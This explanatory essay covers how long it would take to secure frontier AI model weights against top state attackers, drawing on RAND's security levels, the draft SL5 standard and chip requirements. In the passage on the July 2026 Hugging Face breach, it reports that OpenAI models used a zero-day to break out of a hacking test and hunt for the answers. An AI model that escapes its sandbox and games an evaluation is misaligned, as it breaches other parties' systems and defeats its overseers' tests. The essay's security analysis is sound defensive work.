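# How Long It Takes to Secure AI Model Weights Against Top State Attackers, and the Case for Starting Before the Need Is Proven

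## Model weights, state attackers and the five security levels

Securing AI model weights means protecting the core files of advanced AI systems from theft. Governments are the hardest attackers to stop, because a state with a first-rate intelligence service can combine hacking with bribery, burglary and tampering with equipment before delivery. Defences against a determined effort of that kind may take years to build. AI developers can start building them before anyone has shown that they are needed, or wait for the evidence and risk having them too late.

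### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND chose to study weights partly because they embody everything that went into the model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. It also chose them because the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) run to terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing a copy on its way out. A model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

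A stolen copy is valuable because running a model costs so much less than making one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gives an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a finished model (a token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Besides the weights, the thief needs only chips to run the model on and the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would cope with AI-related threats, quotes the RAND team as saying that the thief gets full use of the model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some cases, but not all. Running a very large model for millions of users still requires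 a great many chips.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision, because monitoring and filtering on the developer's own servers do not cover a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that limits on content and use are often in the weights or in layers closely tied to them, so these safeguards are stolen along with the model. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further to try to remove those limits.

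Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Nobody knows how much work this will take for systems far more capable than today's. It may require only ordinary engineering, or it may remain unsolved after a long research effort, and the case for early security investment must be sound despite that uncertainty.

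### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into classes by the resources available to a single operation, which it calls operational capacity (OC). Each definition sets a rough upper limit. An OC3 operation, for example, is about as capable as one with the people, time and money listed in the OC3 definition, or somewhat less. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
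|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
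| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and similar work, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources |

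The names are only illustrations, and where a name and a definition disagree, the definition counts. RAND put disgruntled employees and criminal gangs together in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million. A full OC5 operation would be a large item in either budget, even spread over several years, which fits RAND's remark that the most advanced states mount such operations infrequently. The billion-dollar OC5 budget covers only the operation itself. A state that already has a stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) and a network of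 taps and agents can reuse them at little extra cost, so RAND warns against judging a system's safety by what it would cost an attacker to break in from scratch.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with AI laboratories and government specialists. It adopts the OC5 figures for the adversary it is meant to stop.

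The same government can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers the handful to which the most capable states give top priority. The two classes differ in how badly the state wants the target. A developer deciding whether it needs protection against OC5 therefore has to guess at foreign states' priorities as well as their skill, and that guess can quickly go out of date if the developer's models become much more useful.

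### Five levels of protection

Each security level (SL) corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. The right-hand column below lists a few of the measures RAND adds at each level. Every level also includes all the measures from lower levels.

| Level | What the system should do | Some measures that start at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "Can likely thwart" amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
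| SL2 | "Can likely thwart" most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | "Can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Access to weights only through restricted software interfaces; an insider-threat programme; two independent security layers |
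| SL4 | "Can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing, which protects data even from the operator of the machine that processes it; four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations to which the most capable states give first priority (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weight storage; protection equivalent to the US rules for Top Secret compartmented information; eight independent layers |

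Nobody in this literature presents SL5 as a guarantee. RAND describes a system at any of the first four levels as one that will probably succeed. For SL5, in the last row, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would succeed against "most" operations, and this weaker wording seems deliberate. Thiergart and colleagues keep "could plausibly" in their definition but leave out "most", which makes the goal sound a little firmer than it does in RAND's version.

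SL4 and SL5 differ a good deal in practice, though people sometimes treat them as a single level of "state-proof" security. At SL4 a developer stops trusting general-purpose hardware and software at the critical points and accepts a real loss of convenience and productivity. At SL5 it keeps the weights, except those in production use, on an air-gapped network (one with no connection to outside networks), under transfer rules so strict that even authorised staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room. SL4 includes protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks through electromagnetic emissions, which the TEMPEST standards address. SL5 adds more advanced defences against such indirect leaks and formal verification of key hardware. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not then achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.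 Other experts have since estimated how long that would take.

A security level's definition specifies which attackers a system should stop, while its benchmark lists the minimum measures that RAND estimates the system needs to stop them. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, makes the same distinction between thresholds and the benchmarks for reaching them. RAND cautions that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, repeats this warning. It applies both scales to the know-how behind AI models and introduces separate measures for protecting it.

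A developer could install every item on the SL5 list and still lose its weights to an OC5 operation if the list omits something the attackers know about. Another developer could meet the SL5 definition with different measures. An auditor can check whether the listed measures are in place, but only an attack by a major power would fully test whether a developer meets the definition, and the victim might never learn the result. When a company or government claims a security level, it is therefore worth asking whether it means that it has installed the listed measures or that it can stop the attackers.

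### How RAND built the scale

The levels rest mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people (31 according to the report's conclusion): six national security officials, six prominent figures from the information security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half had worked for frontier AI companies, so they knew the systems, but this may also have influenced their views of which measures a company can bear.

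RAND drew on the literature and these interviews to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to bribery to what RAND calls a military takeover. RAND included a vector only if there was evidence of its successful use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said attackers had used it in operations that never became public.

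The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND asked about a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, and counted the attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The scores are therefore not probabilities that someone will steal the weights of a well-defended laboratory. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave only ranges or remarks. After several rounds of feedback and workshops where the experts could argue in person, RAND condensed the replies into what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a true average. It set aside opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done.

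RAND used these scores to help set the benchmarks, placing each countermeasure in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so the defences against them appear only at the highest levels. RAND then adjusted the lists in further consultations, because measures interact and a good defence needs redundancy.

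The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker in the world, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The first view implies that much of the spending on the higher levels is unnecessary, and the second that it is futile. RAND's position between the two is a reasonable compromise, but that does not show it is correct. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The most controversial measures were those that would badly hurt productivity or company culture.

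### The record of leaks and thefts

RAND counts one publicly known leak, or arguably two, that put a leading model of the day permanently out of its developer's control. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. RAND attributes neither leak to a state.

A breach at an AI company may not reach the weights. In July 2026, a serious breach came to light at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported that it exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but did not report any theft of weights. The intruders were OpenAI's own models, which had used a zero-day to break out of an internal test of their hacking ability and gone looking for the answers. RAND's scale measures attackers in people, time and dollars, and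 the amounts that correspond to each level of attack will change if software can do more of the work. Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources in this way.

The record probably understates what states do. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner sees nothing missing. According to RAND, most of the groups that security specialists call advanced persistent threats, which include state hackers, go undetected for years, and states have used new methods of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Leaks are easier to count because other people can find the leaked model.

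Organisations with far more experience of espionage than any AI company have also suffered severe breaches, including several US intelligence agencies. But outsiders cannot check what the officials told RAND, and the existence of hidden operations does not prove that anyone has taken a particular model. One would expect the public record to be about this short whether or not a state had already copied a frontier model, so it should change an estimate of the OC5 threat very little in either direction.

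## How long experts say the top level would take

Published estimates of how long a developer would need to get protection against OC5 operations run from six months to five years, and a study from August 2026 concludes that engineers can build one kind of SL5 facility today. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the experts were estimating the time needed for different things.

Lead time is the time from the decision to start work on a protection until the protection works. Some parts of SL5 are long-lead items, such as chips with particular security features or shielded buildings, which someone has to design, order or build years before use. Activation time is how long the company then takes to move its models and staff into the new system and turn on the strict rules. Suppose the long-lead items take four years and activation takes six months. A company that already has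 the items is six months from full protection, but one that starts from nothing has a lead time of four and a half years and would finish four years late if it planned only for activation.

Experts' estimates also use different endpoints. "SL5 in three years" could mean that researchers will have invented the protections by then, that a company will have one secure building running, that the whole company will be ready to work at SL5, or that it will actually be doing so. Converting the whole company takes longer than opening one building, and a company that has everything ready may still decide not to use it because strict security slows its researchers down.

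### Where the five-year figure comes from

The most often repeated figure is about five years. It comes from the summary of RAND's 2024 study, where RAND writes that developing, implementing and deploying the critical measures against the most capable attackers would take "significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gives five years only as an example, without a range, a budget, a starting event, or a split between research and construction. It adds that these steps may not happen at all unless somebody actively asks for them.

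RAND's bottom lines for each security level contain no such number. For SL4, RAND mentions possible changes to how data centres are set up and a security team with experience of state attackers. For SL5, it says that the level is "currently not possible" and that companies need more research and development before they can run production models at that level. In its conclusion, RAND says only that some of the efforts may require years.

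By "not possible," RAND meant that nobody in 2024 could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. It thought someone would first have to develop several of the SL5 measures, but it left out any solution that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. It therefore treated SL5 as a large development job, which people can at least try to schedule, whereas they may be unable to schedule a scientific breakthrough.

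Much of RAND's advice concerns quicker work. It lists eight urgent measures and considers most of them feasible within about a year if a company gives them priority:

- a security plan aimed at theft of the weights
- all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems
- fewer people with access
- software interfaces that make copying hard
- an insider-threat programme
- several layers of defence
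- realistic test attacks by outside specialists
- confidential computing

RAND describes the last of these as harder than the others. The rest broadly belong to SL3 or below on its scale, so a company that finished them in a year would be much harder to steal from but still a long way from SL5. To defend against the most capable attackers, RAND lists slower projects that it would be wise to begin soon, including physical limits on bandwidth, special hardware that holds the weights while answering queries, and completely isolated networks. RAND generally recommends mastering one level before investing in the next, but it says an organisation that must climb several levels within a few years may have to start the slow parts of the higher levels immediately.

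People changed the meaning of the five-year figure as they repeated it. Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and previously worked on security at the AI company Anthropic. In February 2024, before the full study came out, he gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, relying on RAND's short interim report. He said that some of the necessary research and development might take as long as five years, but that he did not know enough to judge whether this was true and would love for it not to be. An automatically generated summary posted with the talk omits this doubt and states that achieving Level 5 could take five years of research and development. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, wrote that deploying the measures could take five years, which sounds more like the rollout of finished technology.

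These versions lead to different plans. If five years covers everything from research to deployment, work that began in earnest in mid-2024 would end in mid-2029. If it covers only part of the research, construction would add more time, and the work could easily run into the 2030s. RAND's own wording supports the first reading.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, says in its box on weight security that coordinated effort could bring some improvements relatively quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and facilities "would likely take years". Its only source for either statement is RAND's 2024 study, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The report's wording is also firmer than that of RAND, which wrote that such work "may" take years.

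### Targets and deadlines

Later figures come mostly from people trying to get SL5 built, and describe their goals. Thiergart (2025) presented the SL5 Task Force, which later published the draft standard, in a May 2025 talk (*Security*). The group then had about 40 members, and its mission was to give US AI laboratories the option to deploy SL5 within three years, ideally sooner. She said that the necessary infrastructure effort "needs to happen in one to two years". She thought the field was probably about three years late but could still succeed if it tried very hard.

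The figure of one to two years seems to be based on when she thinks the protection will be needed. She told the audience that human-level AI might be less than two years away, and that more powerful systems would probably follow soon after. That deadline is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't show how fast anyone can redesign a chip or put up a building.

Nevo wrote in 2025 that if US national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, the country would still be "years away" from being able to do it. He proposed a coordinated government effort over two to three years. Its goal is again to have the tools ready to raise security quickly, up to SL5, even if nobody deploys all of them straight away. His plan also includes full-scale secure data centres once prototypes succeed, but he gives no completion date for them. He is therefore not predicting that a company could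 train and run its best models at SL5 within three years.

By March 2026 the Task Force had a 100-person technical track. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier AI infrastructure to be able to reach SL5 by 2028/2029, and laboratories to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. They write that preserving this option requires starting now, because companies cannot add the slow components at short notice. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated web page from the group's parent organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the activation time as three to six months. The page describes a Task Force of about 50 people, so it is probably older than Thiergart and colleagues' draft, and the group may have become a little less optimistic since.

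The main target has also moved: three years from the talk would have ended in May 2028, but the current window runs to the end of 2029. This may only reflect loose wording. The draft lists requirements but gives no construction schedule, and the dates may be partly based on forecasts about AI. Its main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and it mentions that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate such research.

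The date also applies only to the use case in the draft, which is an air-gapped network for training, research and a company's internal use of its models. The draft assumes that a laboratory at this stage will earn more from using its models for research than from selling access to them. Serving a company's best model to the public over the internet at SL5 is a different problem, and in 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model could keep answering queries at all under SL5.

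RAND has since given an answer for a restricted case, purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design that divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them partly through data diodes (devices that let data flow in one direction only), and relies on mathematical proof that the most important components behave as designed. RAND concludes that such centres can be implemented "today using proven technologies".

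This claim is much narrower than a reversal of the 2024 verdict. The facility only runs models that are already trained. Its software is fixed, its outside connections are limited, and few people may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints limit how widely it can be used. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin, so "today" means the technology is available and work can start. A month earlier, *AI Security Priorities*, which RAND researchers co-wrote, listed a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights as something still to be designed and built. The two positions are compatible if a purpose-built centre can manage without such a module, but a company with more ordinary data centres may have to wait for one.

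| Source and date | Time given | Start | End | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | "E.g., five years" | Not stated | Critical measures against the most capable attackers developed, implemented and deployed | Somebody may have to ask for the work |
| Ladish, February 2024 | As long as five years | Not stated | Some of the necessary research and development finished | Retells RAND's interim report; very large spending |
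| Thiergart, May 2025 | Three years, ideally less | May 2025 | US laboratories have the option to deploy SL5 | Industry and government work together |
| Nevo, 2025 | "Years away"; a push of two to three years | Start of a national programme | Tools available for a rapid rise to SL5 | Many US agencies take part; no date for full-scale data centres |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | "Years" | Not stated | Hardware supply chains and facilities secure | Substantial investment; relies on RAND's 2024 study |
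| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | By 2028/2029; activation within six months | Slow work starts now; activation starts when a laboratory chooses it | Option to reach SL5, then SL5 switched on | Air-gapped network for training, research and internal use |
| RAND, August 2026 | Feasible "today" | Detailed design and prototyping still to begin | A purpose-built centre for running finished models | Fixed software, limited connections, restricted entry |

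The estimates in the table fall from five years to three to none, but their end points also change, from measures in place to an option to a single type of facility. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean the job is getting faster. No row gives a time for converting a whole AI company, including its training, research and public service, to SL5. RAND's five-year estimate comes closest, but it covers only a set of measures.

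### How good the evidence is

All of these figures are expert judgements. Nobody has publicly reported building an SL5 system for frontier AI and testing it against top state attackers, so nobody has measured a lead time. The draft standard is version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it substantially.

The estimates also come from a small circle. Nevo led the RAND study and then wrote the 2025 essay. RAND thanked three security specialists by name in 2024, Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, and all three also contributed to the 2026 draft. Ladish had talked to two of RAND's authors before he gave his talk. There may not be many others who understand both AI companies and state hackers. But when several people in this circle mention roughly three to five years, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from groups that had never met.

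Some of these experts also have a stake in the answer. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, co-founded Irregular, a company that sells security tests and assessments to AI laboratories and governments. *AI Security Priorities*, which he also co-wrote, discloses that several of its recommendations match Irregular's services and could enlarge the company's market. RAND had people without such interests review that paper and asked them to look for bias. The incentives don't clearly push the estimates up or down. Someone who wants funding for an SL5 project benefits from a lead time long enough to make the matter urgent but short enough to make success believable. An estimate of "a few years, if we start now" meets both needs, though it may also be correct.

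The contributors to the draft include the head of security at OpenAI, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though according to the draft, being listed does not mean endorsing it. People with this experience know how long it takes to change a large company's systems, but they know less about how long it would take to build an SL5 network for AI, because nobody has built one.

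The experts disagree about whether the work requires new fundamental science, and the answer could change the estimates considerably. Ladish thought it did not, and so considered the problem unusually tractable. He guessed that it would cost about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, though he did not regard this as a well-calibrated estimate. He saw money and incentives as the main obstacles. Thiergart and colleagues are less sure. They want a laboratory to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on its models, and they write that existing methods are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries and that a full solution needs breakthroughs. They also leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state.

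How much these gaps matter depends on what a developer wants to protect. Poisoned data mainly threatens a model's integrity, because an attacker could use it to sabotage the model or plant a hidden weakness. A developer concerned only with theft of the weights could accept some of that risk and finish earlier. A developer that wants everything in the draft would have to wait for research results, and nobody can say when those will arrive.

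Three to five years from a serious, well-funded start is a reasonable working range for an isolated system that a company uses internally. It could take longer, since large projects with unfinished designs often do, and there is no completed project from which to set an upper limit. The evidence for a lower limit is somewhat better. None of these experts claims that a company starting from ordinary commercial security could have the full SL5 protections working within a year, and the six-month figure applies only after the slow work is done.

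### Whether anyone can reach SL5

The most pessimistic experts RAND interviewed think no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, the project has no end date. A model has to run to be useful, so its weights must at some point be readable inside a machine that people built, delivered and maintain. The attackers have years to find a way in and need to succeed only once. They may bribe an engineer, tamper with a component or use a technique that isn't on any public list. RAND warns that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so the defender has to defend well against all of them.

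A more mundane reason for doubt is that a company that cannot tolerate a truly isolated network may add a few closely watched connections, accept hardware from a supplier it has not fully checked, and call the result SL5. It would then have spent the money and years without getting the protection, and its managers might take greater risks with the model because they believed it was safe.

The usual reply to sceptics is that a system can reach SL5 without being able to stop every state attack. Even a system that meets the definition may lose to some OC5 operations. OC5 is also limited to a budget of a billion dollars, and a government that regarded a rival's model as a matter of national survival could spend far more. SL5 doesn't cover that case, so it could still be possible even if the sceptics are right that no measures would hold against a state's very highest priority.

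This reply is sound, but if Thiergart is right about the value of future models, some governments might go beyond the OC5 ceiling in exactly the situation for which people want SL5. She expects models able to automate AI research to be among the most valuable resources on earth, with correspondingly strong incentives to attack them. SL5 would then delay an attack and make it more expensive, but would not guarantee that it fails. This is consistent with Thiergart's own claim, since she is certain only that defenders can make attacks much more expensive. Delay can still be valuable because a model that takes three years to steal may be three years old by the time the thief has it.

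The two sides also tend to have different systems in mind. In 2024 RAND agreed with the sceptics that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was not feasible. The case for SL5 is stronger for weights in an isolated facility with few staff and fixed software, which RAND now believes people can build. The ordinary work of an AI company falls between these two cases, with hundreds of researchers wanting to train, change and study a model every day. The experts' disagreement about this kind of work is the hardest to resolve by argument.

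It would help if both sides put numbers on their claims, for example an 80 per cent chance that an OC5 operation fails over two years. RAND uses the words "plausibly" and "most" instead of giving such figures. A partial test may also be possible. Nevo proposes small pilot facilities and regular exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems with the methods a hostile state would use. If such a team stole the weights from a pilot facility within a few months, the sceptics would have their evidence before anyone paid for a full-scale one.

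## Chips and supply chains

To run a model, a developer has to decrypt its weights inside an AI accelerator, a chip (usually a graphics processor, or GPU) built for the arithmetic AI models need. The accelerator sits in a server whose ordinary processor, operating system and drivers (the "host") send it work and move data in and out. On a conventional machine, whoever controls the host can read the accelerator's memory.

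Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to keep the weights safe even when an attacker has taken over the host, tapped the wires between chips or got hold of the hardware. Software on the host can't do this, because an attacker who has taken over the host controls that software, and one who has tapped the wires can bypass it.

### What the chip has to do

The draft SL5 standard calls for six features, which are easiest to understand by following a set of weights into a chip.

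The chip first needs an identity that nobody can copy. The manufacturer gives it a secret key during production, for example by burning microscopic fuses in the silicon, and a secure element stores the key where the host cannot access it. Engineers call this hardware the root of trust, because all later checks depend on it. *Tessera* (2026), a research design for chips in devices outside data centres, shows how such a key can protect a model. The developer encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key, then encrypts that key so that only one chip can recover it, which prevents a thief from using a copied file on any other chip. When a program tries to load the model, a secure part of the chip checks the program's identity before releasing the 256-bit key to the decryption circuit.

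The owner of the weights also wants proof that the chip is genuine and in a safe state before sending it anything. The chip supplies this proof through attestation. It measures its firmware (its built-in control software) as it starts up and signs the measurements with a protected key, so the owner can check them without relying on the host. Accelerators that run one model together must also authenticate each other.

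Once the encrypted weights arrive, the accelerator has to block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and it must finish encrypting its results before restoring that access. The accelerator has to control this memory isolation itself, because otherwise an attacker with administrator rights on the server could switch it off.

Large models run on many accelerators, which exchange data over fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The draft requires the hardware to encrypt these links, so that an attacker who taps the wires can't read the data.

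The accelerator must also run only signed code. It should reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature even if the attacker has full control of the host, because modified firmware could turn off the isolation, attestation and encryption. The small programs that carry out a model's calculations must also be signed. Even then, an attacker may be able to run several approved operations in an order that leaks the weights, which the draft calls a composition attack.

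Tamper protection covers the places where the weights have to be readable, mainly the compute cores and the accelerator's memory. A chip might detect that someone is opening it and erase its secrets. The draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation, based on its assessment of its risks, so it gives chip designers less guidance on this feature than on any other.

A chip's security features depend heavily on one another. For example, an attacker who extracts the identity key from a single chip in a laboratory could build a fake accelerator that passes attestation, and the owner might then send it the weights.

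### From requirement to installed machine

Memory isolation is a good feature to trace through the design process because it affects so much of the chip. For the buyer, it starts as a clause in a purchase contract. Thiergart and colleagues tell organisations to list security features in the contract as functional requirements and to raise them while the chip company is still working on the architecture.

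In the architecture phase, the company decides which part of the chip will control the access rules and how data will get in and out while the host is locked out. Drivers, debugging tools and crash recovery tend to rely on the host being able to read the accelerator's memory, so this decision creates work for many teams. Engineers then turn the architecture into circuits and test them in simulation. At tape-out, the company releases the finished design for manufacture.

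A factory then produces the chips, the manufacturer installs the keys and tests the chips, and server makers build them into racks. The draft calls for the buyer to examine a sample before accepting a delivery. Its engineers would try to read protected memory from the host, check that attestation produces valid proofs, and confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. If the sample passes, the buyer can install the chips in the isolated network and start moving its software over.

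After tape-out, the manufacturer can still fix some faults by signing and releasing corrected firmware, but firmware cannot add a circuit that the chip doesn't have. A buyer who asks for accelerator-controlled isolation at that point therefore has to wait for the next generation. The wait may be even longer, because chip companies work on several generations at once and the next architecture may already be settled.

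Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop, but they don't say how long each step takes. NVIDIA's public announcements are a rough check on that claim. The company described confidential computing on its H100 chip in August 2023 and, according to VentureBeat, announced a version covering a whole rack of machines at the CES trade show in January 2026. The announcements came nearly two and a half years apart, even though NVIDIA was already committed to the technology and could sell it to ordinary businesses. These dates don't show when the engineering began or how long each phase took, but they make it hard to believe that a buyer could get a new hardware protection within a few months.

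A single AI developer may also have trouble persuading a chip company to change its plans. Several buyers with the same written requirement would have more influence. Rekhi, Goren and Guo's *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* reports on a January 2026 meeting at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about hardware security priorities. NIST lists procurement requirements and industry consortia among the ways to give suppliers an incentive. In July 2026, NIST put Thiergart's SL5 standard and a separate federal framework for AI data centre security on the same conference programme. That is progress, but chip designers need a settled specification, and the people writing these standards are still deciding what to require. The draft SL5 standard leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

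### What current accelerators offer

The draft's main example of a commercial chip is NVIDIA's Blackwell, which is one generation behind the company's current chips. Blackwell offers confidential computing, but its memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment (a protected area for code and data) in the host's processor. An attacker who breaks that environment could undermine Blackwell's protection too. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks and that current products have no defense against composition attacks.

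NVIDIA's newer platform, Vera Rubin, closes part of the gap. NVIDIA describes it as the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack, which contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus, including all the NVLink connections. StorageReview gives much the same account, but both probably rely on NVIDIA's announcement, and neither report is an independent test. NVIDIA says the system is in full production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

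Vera Rubin provides much of the link encryption that SL5 requires, but it seems to deal with a compromised host differently from the SL5 draft. The draft calls for an accelerator that can lock out a host the attacker already controls. NVIDIA has extended the protected environment across the processors as well as the GPUs, which suggests that the owner of the weights must still trust the processor. A buyer would have to test whether Rubin can lock out a compromised host.

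The larger doubt is whether the chip can resist physical attack. Encrypted buses stop an attacker from reading the weights by clipping a probe to a wire, but the weights are still readable inside the compute cores. NVIDIA's claims about encryption don't imply that the chip would withstand months of work in a state laboratory, and a buyer shouldn't assume it would without a specific commitment and outside tests.

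NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also advertises that companies can move any model into a protected environment without changing their code. This suits a hospital or bank that wants to keep its data from a cloud provider. At SL5, the model's owner must also guard against leaks from the protected code itself, so an environment that accepts any workload needs strict extra rules about what may run in it.

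Commercial demand probably explains much of this pattern. *AI Security Priorities* reports that enterprises and governments increasingly want assurance that an AI provider's own staff cannot see their data. Chip companies can sell encryption and attestation to all of these customers, but far fewer need a chip that resists a foreign intelligence service with physical access to it. Chip companies should therefore build some SL5 features without special effort by AI developers, though they may not add tamper protection unless somebody pays for it.

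Confidential computing depends on more than better chips. *AI Security Priorities* warns that the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them could expose the weights. Most existing projects focus on running finished models, although training involves equally sensitive material. The field also lacks a common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers' hardware.

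### A module that holds the weights

A secure weight module would avoid most of that complexity. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a purpose-built device that stores the weights and does all the computation on them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. Outsiders could send it a query and receive an answer, but the device would have no command for reading out the weights.

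The idea resembles the hardware security modules that banks and other organisations use to keep cryptographic keys, but a weight module would be far harder to build. Keys are tiny and need only simple operations, whereas a weight module would have to hold terabytes and do an enormous amount of arithmetic for every answer, so its protected enclosure would have to contain something close to a full GPU. *AI Security Priorities* suggests separating a memory that the owner can write only once from the area for inputs and results, with fixed pathways between the two. An independent monitor would check that the chip performs only valid operations. The goal is to keep the performance loss below about 10 per cent.

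Because the device is simple, engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that its critical parts behave as intended. That is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

*AI Security Priorities* describes such a module as likely several years away and lists separate research projects that must succeed before it can be built. One is to design an interface that limits how much each answer reveals about the model, because an attacker with enough answers can train an imitation without access to the weights, a technique known as distillation. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key-storage device can safely offer, but no comparable body of research exists for AI models.

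Another project is a tamper-resistance specification for OC5 attackers, since existing US standards for cryptographic hardware were not explicitly designed to stop them. *AI Security Priorities* cites leading firms' estimates that developing resistance to state-level tampering takes 18 months to four years. This is one of the few published durations for any of the hardware work, but it comes from a five-page chapter in a 2023 book on data protection and encryption, so it is presumably not a schedule for protecting a device as large and hot as an AI accelerator. It also covers only one part of the module.

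Another limit of the proposal is that the module only runs finished models. Developers must first train the model on ordinary accelerators, where the weights are exposed to all the attacks described above. Researchers who want to retrain the model or study its internal workings would also need access outside the module. A thief who cannot open the module could target those machines instead. The module could make deploying a model much safer, but it would do little to protect the training and research clusters that the SL5 draft mainly concerns.

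*AI Security Priorities* ranks the module eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. Both score near the bottom on cost-effectiveness, at 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 2.29 for an online library of security guidance. The formula divides importance by the effort required and by the number of groups already at work, so large hardware projects can be expected to score low. A developer that needs SL5 can't reach it by choosing easier projects from the list instead.

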